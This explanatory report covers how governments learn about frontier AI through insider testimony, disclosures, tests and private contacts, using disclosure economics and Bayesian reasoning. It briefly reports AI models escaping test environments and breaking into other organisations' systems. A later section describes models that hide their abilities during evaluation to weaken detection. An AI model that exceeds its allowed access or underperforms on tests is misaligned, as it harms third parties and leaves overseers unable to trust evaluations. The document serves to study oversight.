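# Insider testimony and systematic data in how governments track frontier AI

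## What governments need to know about frontier AI and who can tell them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A handful of companies build them. Governments that want to regulate or prepare for these models have to learn about them from outside, and they rely on two kinds of evidence. Insider testimony is what current or former staff of AI companies say they know or believe, privately or publicly. Systematic data is information gathered by a fixed rule, through required reports, standardized tests or regular statistics. The two overlap, since company staff also write many of the required reports.

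*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls the aim of all this "situational awareness". In the paper, the term means a government's ability to monitor new AI capabilities and risks and to understand what they imply for national security and society.

### What officials have to find out

Officials need to know what unreleased models can do, how fast AI is progressing, how companies use models in their own work, what has gone wrong, and how well companies guard their models against theft and tampering.

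The gap between released and unreleased models seems to be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. In one public example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But an official can infer little from a proof about whether the same model could break into a power company's network. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies disclose more useful facts: how their internal models relate to their public ones, how the internal models score on a few standard tests,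 and whether those models have suddenly become much more capable in a field such as hacking.

Even specialists' estimates of the speed of AI progress differ widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which is a 9-fold to 3,600-fold reduction after two years. This range matters a great deal to any government whose rules apply only above some amount of training computation. Companies could supply better clues by reporting, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, what share of the computing they use to run models internally goes to the models that do their research and engineering. A shift of computing and staff toward internal use can indicate how quickly companies are automating AI research.

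Much of what outsiders know about how AI companies use their models internally comes from executives' remarks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) collects several, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code, and a goal set by OpenAI's Sam Altman of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". An official would want to know more specifically which tasks the models do, whether they run for minutes or days without human steering, and what proportion of the changes to a training system a human expert reviews. Such disclosure is under discussion in Washington. In October 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use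 AI to build new models.

Most of the known incidents involving frontier AI are ones that companies have disclosed. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, and Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

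Security is perhaps the hardest of the five to judge from outside. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of security levels that runs from SL1, enough to deter hobby hackers, to SL5, which should withstand the world's most skilled attackers. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that Google described Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", and that nobody outside the companies could say exactly where each one stood. It also reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

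### Why the companies hold most of the answers

Governments knew a good deal about nuclear weapons because they ran the work at Los Alamos, and about the early internet because they funded it through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Egan and colleagues contrast this with AI, where American private investment reached $109.1 billion in 2024 and private firms own almost 94% of the country's AI computing capacity. Expertise has moved to the private sector along with the investment.

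Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says they may withhold information about capabilities because of competition and about incidents to protect their reputations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. But Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers, so even without secrecy, on some points there may be no insider who could have warned an official in advance.

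The gap widens when companies deploy models internally, meaning that they use them in their own work, often before release or without releasing them at all. Kwon and Casper reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues also include models that outsiders can buy, provided the company uses them for work that shapes its research or infrastructure. The broader definition is more useful to officials because a model on public sale may have very different capabilities inside the company that made it.

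Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so a government learns only what the company chooses to tell it. By contrast, they note, American nuclear plants have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before they begin testing.

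The internal version of a model may also differ from the one outsiders can try. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they can let internal systems rewrite experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Internal systems also don't always have a natural point for review, because engineers keep training them and connecting them to other systems, and staff can come to rely on an experiment daily without anything resembling a launch.

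A regulator may need to know how much computing a model took, or what it does, to show that a law applies, but may have no power to demand those facts until the law applies. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, officials could request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

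Companies sometimes volunteer detailed information. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic, which published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a leap in hacking ability, before releasing it. But commercial incentives mostly discourage disclosure. AI Frontiers argues that a system that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot buy it. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It would also make the model harder to observe, and governments would lose market signals about the systems they most need to understand.

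### From a private conversation to a state test

The channels through which governments learn about frontier AI can be roughly ordered by how much the source, rather than a rule, decides what officials hear.

Private conversations are at one end, where an executive or researcher picks the subject and may leave no record. Remarks to journalists under a promise of anonymity are similar, though they reach everyone at once. Whistleblowers come next. They are workers who report wrongdoing or danger at their employer, whether internally, to an authority or to the public. They may act against the company's wishes, but they still choose what to report. Open letters belong here too. Current and former staff argued in one cited by CSET, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were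 not yet illegal.

The documents that companies publish about themselves are further along, above all the system card, in which a company reports its tests of a new model. Companies have discretion over what they publish, but laws such as California's SB 53 require them to report some information. Outside assessors come next, since they can examine a model or a company's practices for themselves. At the far end, public bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. These tests are called pre-deployment evaluations when they examine a model's abilities and behaviour before release.

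But a fixed procedure does not guarantee that the results reach a government. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to Mascellino, the auditors report to that committee, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Government testing can also be opaque. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the White House had not published it, so outsiders could not judge the procedure.

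### The evidence dilemma

All this matters more because governments cannot comfortably wait until the facts are in. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI evolves so quickly that a government that responds early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while one that delays could leave society vulnerable to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same term and traces the problem partly to information that developers keep proprietary.

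How evenly the two risks balance is debatable. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that some mistakes of waiting too long are nearly impossible to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run the finished model, and it is hard to prove to a rival state that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Barnett adds that governments may be unable to tell when they have passed the "point of no return". If so, a plan to act once the evidence is clear could fail without anyone noticing. Egan and colleagues warn that blunt regulation could undermine American innovation, though they think a disaster could too, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades.

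Governments could treat rules that produce information differently from rules that restrict development. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that postponing transparency rules because the evidence is thin is self-defeating, since those rules would produce the evidence. This is persuasive for reporting and testing, but much less so for a ban or a pause, where a mistake would do far more harm. Disclosure also has risks. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that publicly reports a large shift of computing toward internal research may spur its competitors to do the same. They propose giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted assessors and publishing summaries.

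Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while empowering public bodies to verify the claims. The weakness of this approach is that the evidence that would justify tougher rules has to come largely from the firms that would be subject to them.

### Four questions to put to any evidence

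For any evidence about frontier AI, an official can ask what the source can see, who decides what to pass on, whether anyone can check the evidence, and how soon it arrives.

Sources often cover less than they appear to. In an incident report, for example, a company tells an authority about a harmful or dangerous event involving its model, so the report covers only a failure. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators who depend on such reports cannot see normal operations, and so have no baseline for recognising gradual change.

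Even when the law requires companies to report, they can still have the power to decide what to pass on. California and New York let companies set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose this if it judged each change too small to count.

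Mills's story about unreleased models is hard for officials to check, because they cannot question its unnamed sources or compare their accounts with the companies' internal test results. The accounts may well be accurate, and more than two dozen sources is a lot for a news report.

Reporting deadlines vary even for the same event. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Summaries of the risks from internal use are due only once a quarter, and the model may have changed many times by then.

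## What an interested source's words and silence are worth

An AI company that briefs a regulator and an employee who warns one both have a stake in what the regulator concludes. Since about 1980, economists have studied how a listener should treat such sources. Much depends on whether the listener can check what the source says. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes. In one, a source can withhold facts but can't falsify them, as when a company decides whether to show an official an audited test report. In the other, it can say anything without penalty, as when a company makes a reassuring remark that leaves no record. Most real dealings fall between the two.

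The worked examples below use round, illustrative numbers. None is an estimate for a real company or model.

### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose each company tests a model and gets a safety score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. It can publish the score or keep quiet, but it cannot fake one. If no company published, an official would guess 50 for all of them, so every company that scored above 50 would do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, the official knows that the silent ones scored below 50 and guesses 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 want to publish, which lowers the guess for the rest to 12.5, and so on until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

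Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved it for a salesman facing a buyer and suggested that similar games could describe a regulated firm and its regulator. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. If unravelling held for AI, governments that banned lying and stayed suspicious would hardly need disclosure laws.

But the argument works only if the listener can tell that the source is withholding something. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no regulator of AI companies can do.

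Listeners also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 212 students at New York University play a simple version of the game. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to the other player, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for being accurate, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. Players almost always showed a 4 or a 5, but showed a 2 only 41% of the time and a 1 only 6%. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, but guesses about them averaged 2.02, so a player with a 2 lost nothing by hiding it.

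The players were students competing for a few dollars, not regulators, though a replication with a more mixed group of 120 people gave similar results. Feedback did help. When players learned the true number after every round, their behaviour moved towards unravelling. Guesses also improved when players saw how often others had shown or hidden each number. Officials who deal with AI companies seldom get either kind of feedback, since a test result that a company keeps to itself may never become known.

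### When a company may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. The explanation economists take from the paper is that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

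Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford lecture, shows how to find the score below which a company stays silent. At that cut-off, the company must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so its score has to equal the official's guess for a silent company. That guess is an average over companies with no result, whose expected score is 50, and companies hiding a score below the cut-off. If *p* is the chance that a company has no result and *T* is the cut-off, then for evenly spread scores

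*T* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*²/200] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*/100],

which simplifies to *T* = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*).

| Chance that a company has a result | It hides scores below about | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

When only half of companies have a test result, silence is a mild bad sign, because most silent companies have nothing to publish. If 90% have a result, most silent companies are withholding one, and an official can draw a much harsher conclusion. Requiring companies to run a test therefore makes it harder for them to hide a bad result by staying silent, even if publication remains voluntary.

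In this model, chance determines whether a company has a result, but real companies decide what to test, and a disclosure rule can affect that decision. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that when disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so testing carries little risk. If the law makes firms publish whatever they find, testing is less attractive and they do less of it. The paper shows that either system can serve the public better, depending on the costs. But if the government could perfectly control what firms test, it should also make them disclose the results.

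Regulators can only partly control what companies learn about their own products. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI law could likewise require a company to test its model's hacking ability but not whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Frontier developers probably learn a lot about their models' abilities regardless of the law, because they need the results to improve the models. They are more likely to remain deliberately ignorant of dangers that have no commercial relevance.

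Smith notes that managers volunteer bad news more often than the theory predicts, and suggests that they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they wait. Anthropic might have similar motives for reporting its own models' intrusions.

### When the company is ahead of its rivals

Disclosure can itself harm a company, for instance by giving away trade secrets. In the example above, suppose every company has a result and publishing it does harm equivalent to losing 10 points. A company then hides any score below 20, even though the official knows the score exists. Smith says such models are commonly criticized for assuming that the harm is the same for every firm. It probably differs among AI companies.

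*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it warns less often.

The motivating case is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding says that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

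In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find the danger are technically advanced. Of these advanced laboratories, 18% warn the public, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting produces more warnings, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share of them. If the reward is large enough, the warnings raise the overall risk of an accident.

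Letting laboratories also warn defenders confidentially works much better in the model. The share of laboratories that report the danger rises to between 31% and 33% in both groups, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. The model assumes that the confidential reports never reach the rival, and it leaves out much of a real race, such as several competitors and repeated decisions. Still, the reason for withholding seems realistic, and it implies that officials should be least reassured by silence from the company that is furthest ahead.

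A deeper problem is that the unravelling argument assumes everyone knows what the source wants the listener to believe. An AI company may want investors to think its model is powerful, regulators to think it is safe and rivals to think it is nothing special. A finding that the model can break into computers would help the company with investors but hurt it with regulators and rivals, so silence about it could have several explanations.

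Even in simpler markets, the best firms sometimes don't disclose their quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site, cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings. Jin and colleagues mention one theory that the best sellers stay silent to set themselves apart from middling ones that are eager to disclose.

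### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what officials hear in conversation comes without proof. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a listener can learn from a source who knows more, has different interests and can lie freely. They found that the source in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn.

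Suppose the company knows its model's safety score but can't prove it, and always wants the official to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. If the official took exact figures at face value, a company with a score of 60 would claim 70. The official would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and soon the official could learn nothing from exact figures.

Two vague messages can remain credible, "below 30" and "above 30". The official responds to each by guessing the middle of its range, 15 or 65. A company with a score of 20 wants the official to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below 30". A company with a score of 35 wants the official to believe 45, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "above 30". A company with a score of exactly 30 does equally well with either message. Neither the 20 nor the 35 has a reason to lie, but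 the official can't distinguish a 35 from a 95.

If the company wanted to shift the official's belief by only 2 points, the same reasoning would allow up to five ranges. If the company wanted a shift of 25 points or more, its statements would convey nothing. In the limiting cases, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, a source can reveal everything if its interests match the listener's and nothing if they are directly opposed.

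The same logic applies to a worried employee who wants the official to believe the score is 10 points lower than it is. Such a person may be honest about whether the danger is large or small, but their exact probability of disaster deserves less trust.

Repeated dealings and penalties for lying can make a source's statements more reliable than they are in this model, because a source who misleads an official once may lose access or face prosecution. But officials often don't know how biased an AI company is, or even in which direction. Economists usually treat an admission of danger as more credible because it goes against the speaker's interest. If the admission also advertises the technology's power, as the "fear-based marketing" remark implies, it is less credible.

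### Reporting the best of ten runs

A company can mislead without saying anything false if it runs a test many times and reports only the result it likes. Suppose a model's scores on independent runs follow a bell curve with a true average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. The highest of ten scores averages about 65, and the highest of 27 about 70. On a test of dangerous abilities, where a company would prefer a low score, the lowest of ten averages about 35.

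Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

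The researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names to see how much scores vary by chance. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the site's margin of error, so a company could gain several places by entering the same model twice. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they too are an interested source. But anyone with access to the site could repeat the experiment.

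If a company tests versions of a model that really differ and releases the one that scored highest, part of that version's advantage is real, and only the part due to luck will disappear in use. Scores are more misleading when the version that earned them differs from the one people get, or when each score comes from a different version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Outsiders could not have worked that out from the scores alone, and here insider testimony corrected data that looked systematic.

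Milgrom also considers a listener who can take in only a few results. The source shows the most favourable ones, and the listener should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst result shown. This defence fails if the listener doesn't know how many results exist. An official who sees a score of 65 and knows it was the best of ten can estimate that a typical score is about 50, but one who doesn't know will take 65 as typical. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

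### How far a warning should change an official's mind

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's unreleased model is seriously dangerous, and then a worker in a position to know warns that it is. Such a worker would give this warning 60% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not.

In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the worker would warn in 60 of them. The worker would also warn in 90 of the 900 where it was not real. So 60 of the 150 warnings would be correct, and after a warning the official should put the chance of danger at 40%.

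A quicker calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The official multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 6 to get 6 to 9, which is again a probability of 40%.

If a second worker who has examined the model separately also warns of the danger, the official multiplies by 6 again. The odds become 36 to 9, a chance of 80%. But if the second worker is only repeating the first, the second warning was certain to follow whether or not the danger was real, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 40%. Intelligence agencies have had this problem with human sources who repeated one another.

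The official often won't know which case applies. If there is an even chance that the second worker is only repeating the first, the two warnings justify about 49%, much closer to the figure for one warning than for two. For a story with as many sources as Mills's, the important number is how many learned of the danger for themselves.

The number of people who could have warned but didn't also matters. Suppose twenty workers have each examined the model independently, and the official hears only that at least one of them is alarmed. Even if the model is safe, the chance that at least one of the twenty raises a false alarm is 88%. The news should therefore raise the official's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to only about 11%. This is the best-of-ten problem again, with people instead of test runs.

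Silence from workers can be evidence too. With the original figures, silence from a worker who could have warned lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 5%. If fear of being fired or sued made workers far more reluctant, so that they warned only 20% of the time when the danger was real and 2% when it wasn't, silence would lower the estimate only to about 8%. A warning would raise it from 10% to 53%, because workers with much to lose rarely warn when there is no danger.

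This calculation depends on rates that officials can only guess at. Doctors can estimate how often a medical test is wrong from thousands of past patients, but few past warnings about frontier AI have been confirmed or refuted. If workers raised false alarms 30% of the time instead of 10%, a single warning would justify a probability of only 18%. The calculation is still useful because officials must state their assumptions to do it and can then see which ones matter most.

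An official can learn more from a test than from another conversation. Suppose the official who has heard one warning and puts the danger at 40% gets the result of a test that detects 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. A positive result raises the chance of danger to about 91%, and a negative one lowers it to about 12%. These figures assume that the test is new information. If the worker gave the warning after seeing the same test result, the official would be counting it twice.

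They also assume that the model doesn't hide what it can do. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a possibly hostile model, in which a well-designed test is one the model can't distinguish from real use. If the model can sometimes tell the difference, and hides enough of its ability to cut detection from 80% to 40%, a negative result lowers the chance of danger only from 40% to about 30%. A positive result would still raise it to 84%. Concealment therefore reduces the value of a negative result much more than that of a positive one.

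## Briefings, advisers and private contacts

Officials learn much of what they know about frontier AI from conversations that no law requires. Companies brief them, executives invite them to dinner, and colleagues who once worked at an AI company explain what a new result means. In January 2025, for example, Sam Altman spoke with Donald Trump by phone for 25 minutes, days before Trump's inauguration. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, reported that Altman said the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hypothetical point at which AI matches human intelligence, during Trump's term. Altman was then preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's plans for AI.

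Other contacts concern a particular model. In September 2026, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reported on the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra, the first model to reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Altman described the review as a "productive process".

People also carry knowledge between government and outside organisations. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists among the company's advisers David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the paper by Egan and colleagues. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the Biden adviser Jason Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the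 White House from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Both men had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people call a conflict of interest.

A government can quickly lose what it learns through advisers and private contacts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks had moved to an advisory council, Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and the National Cyber Director's head of policy planned to leave too. The cyber director was also feuding with the Treasury Secretary over the response to AI. A company that briefs one side of such a dispute can't assume the other will hear about it.

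### What private contact does well

A company can call an official on the day it discovers something, whereas the next quarterly summary might be three months away. A conversation can also cover things that no reporting rule anticipated. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, found such a gap in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. The order required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but they had no duty to tell the government about a dangerous ability that a researcher noticed during development, outside any formal test.

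Engineers often have a sense of a model that its test scores don't capture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which interviews its engineering teams as well as running formal evaluations. NVIDIA says it does this because the interviews reveal "developers' intuitive understandings" and "early warning signs of risks". If a company needs to interview its own engineers to understand its models, a government that reads only the test results is probably missing relevant information.

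Insiders can also tell an official what to ask for. Someone who has never trained a model might ask whether it is safe, while someone who has would ask which version the company tested, how many times it ran the test and whether the safeguards were switched on.

The drawback is that useful information tends to come with advocacy. A current or former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime. The staffer said the former officials gave Congress helpful information "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals."

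### What 17 interviews found about industry influence

That remark comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the most detailed study of these channels in American AI policy. The paper is about regulatory capture, which it defines as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. In January and February 2024, the lead researcher held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. One was with a congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. The rest, four of them in Europe, were with people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The interviewees looked at a table of ways an industry can influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most for AI.

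| Channel | Interviews that raised it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and promoting sympathetic researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or sharing only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives |
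| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists, who then influence officials |

Some of the examples are quite ordinary and need not involve false statements. One interviewee said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Another said that companies host workshops where they help define the main risks of AI. Companies also share examples of responsible AI use selectively, which can suggest that regulation is hardly needed.

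Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about companies securing weak rules or none, and less about companies securing strict rules that shut out competitors.

The table shows how often experts raised a channel, which is weak evidence of how far it changed any decision. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. The researchers chose people partly for convenience and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The sample also included no one whose listed role was in an executive agency, although such agencies receive many of the briefings. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers instead searched news articles for evidence of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns. But press coverage is a poor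 guide to what people say in private meetings.

### How an official comes to depend on a source

Source capture, which is narrower than regulatory capture, occurs when an official or assessor depends so much on a source that the source's interests shape their conclusions. It can happen to an honest person, and it can distort an assessment even if no policy follows.

One cause is the need for access. Since the review of Astra was voluntary, OpenAI could in principle decline the next one. An official who knows this might soften a critical finding without being asked. Outside assessors who need a company's permission to test its models have a similar problem. A legal power to demand information would help, because the official would no longer need the company's goodwill.

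Politics can also interfere with access from the government's side, because officials who resent a company may discount an accurate warning from it. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staffers had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI.

Influence is harder to detect when officials share the industry's outlook, because they sincerely believe their conclusions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise that they lack knowledge then turn to firms with a stake in the answer. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only "the builders"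 understand AI. One said that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". However, no interviewee suggested that regulators saw themselves as part of the AI industry, whereas some research says that financial regulators saw themselves as part of the banking industry.

An official may agree with a company because the company is right, so agreement is not evidence of capture. A better check is whether the official can defend the conclusion using evidence the company did not supply, and can say what would change their mind.

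The hope of a future job in industry can influence officials before any company makes an offer. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Other experts did not consider this a major problem at the time.

In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The group campaigns against such moves and defines the industry broadly enough to include Amazon and Palantir. Many of the people it names had worked on defence or diplomacy. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out. Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staffers who had dealt with AI policy and found that most of the top figures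 had gone to universities and think tanks.

Neither count can show whether the prospect of a job affected anyone's judgement in government. Expertise in AI could explain both why an official had influence and why a company later hired them. A change in how an official treated a company once job talks began would be stronger evidence, and an ethics office could look for that. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger conflict-of-interest reviews, AI training for the people who conduct them, and better pay for regulators.

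### The cost of keeping insiders out

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues discloses in its author list that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic and that Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. According to the list, both completed their work on the report in their previous posts. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

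Cuéllar moved to Anthropic in August, three months before the Carnegie report came out, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief* reports that Cuéllar had also served since January on the trust that helps govern Anthropic. These ties don't suggest misconduct, but they give readers a reason to look closely at recommendations that would suit the companies, such as letting them design their own safety practices. Other recommendations would place more demands on the companies, including stronger outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

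Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive governments of much of the available expertise, because few people understand frontier AI well and many of them have worked for the companies or expect to. One interviewee compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Wei and colleagues themselves consider some industry participation inevitable, and also desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a better view of the technology. An agency without insiders might also be easier to mislead, since its staff would be less likely to notice that a company had reported only the best of many test runs.

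A reasonable compromise is to let people with ties to a company explain the evidence, require them to declare those ties, and leave decisions about the company to someone who has none. Even this is difficult for a small agency, where the only person who understands a test may be a former employee of the company that ran it.

### What the White House knew about AGI

In March 2025, the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein published an interview with Buchanan titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan had been the White House special adviser on AI and, according to Harvard's *Ben Buchanan*, had coordinated the Biden administration's AI work. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* says that he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and was trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously.

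The title implies that the government had evidence the public lacked. But Buchanan argued, in a quotation Marcus includes in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, that one can "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology is coming soon. Outsiders can check that kind of reasoning because many of the relevant trends, such as scores on standard tests, are public. According to Marcus, Klein's confidence rested largely on what people in industry and government had said. An official who hears the same forecast from both groups should ask whether the government was only repeating what companies had told it.

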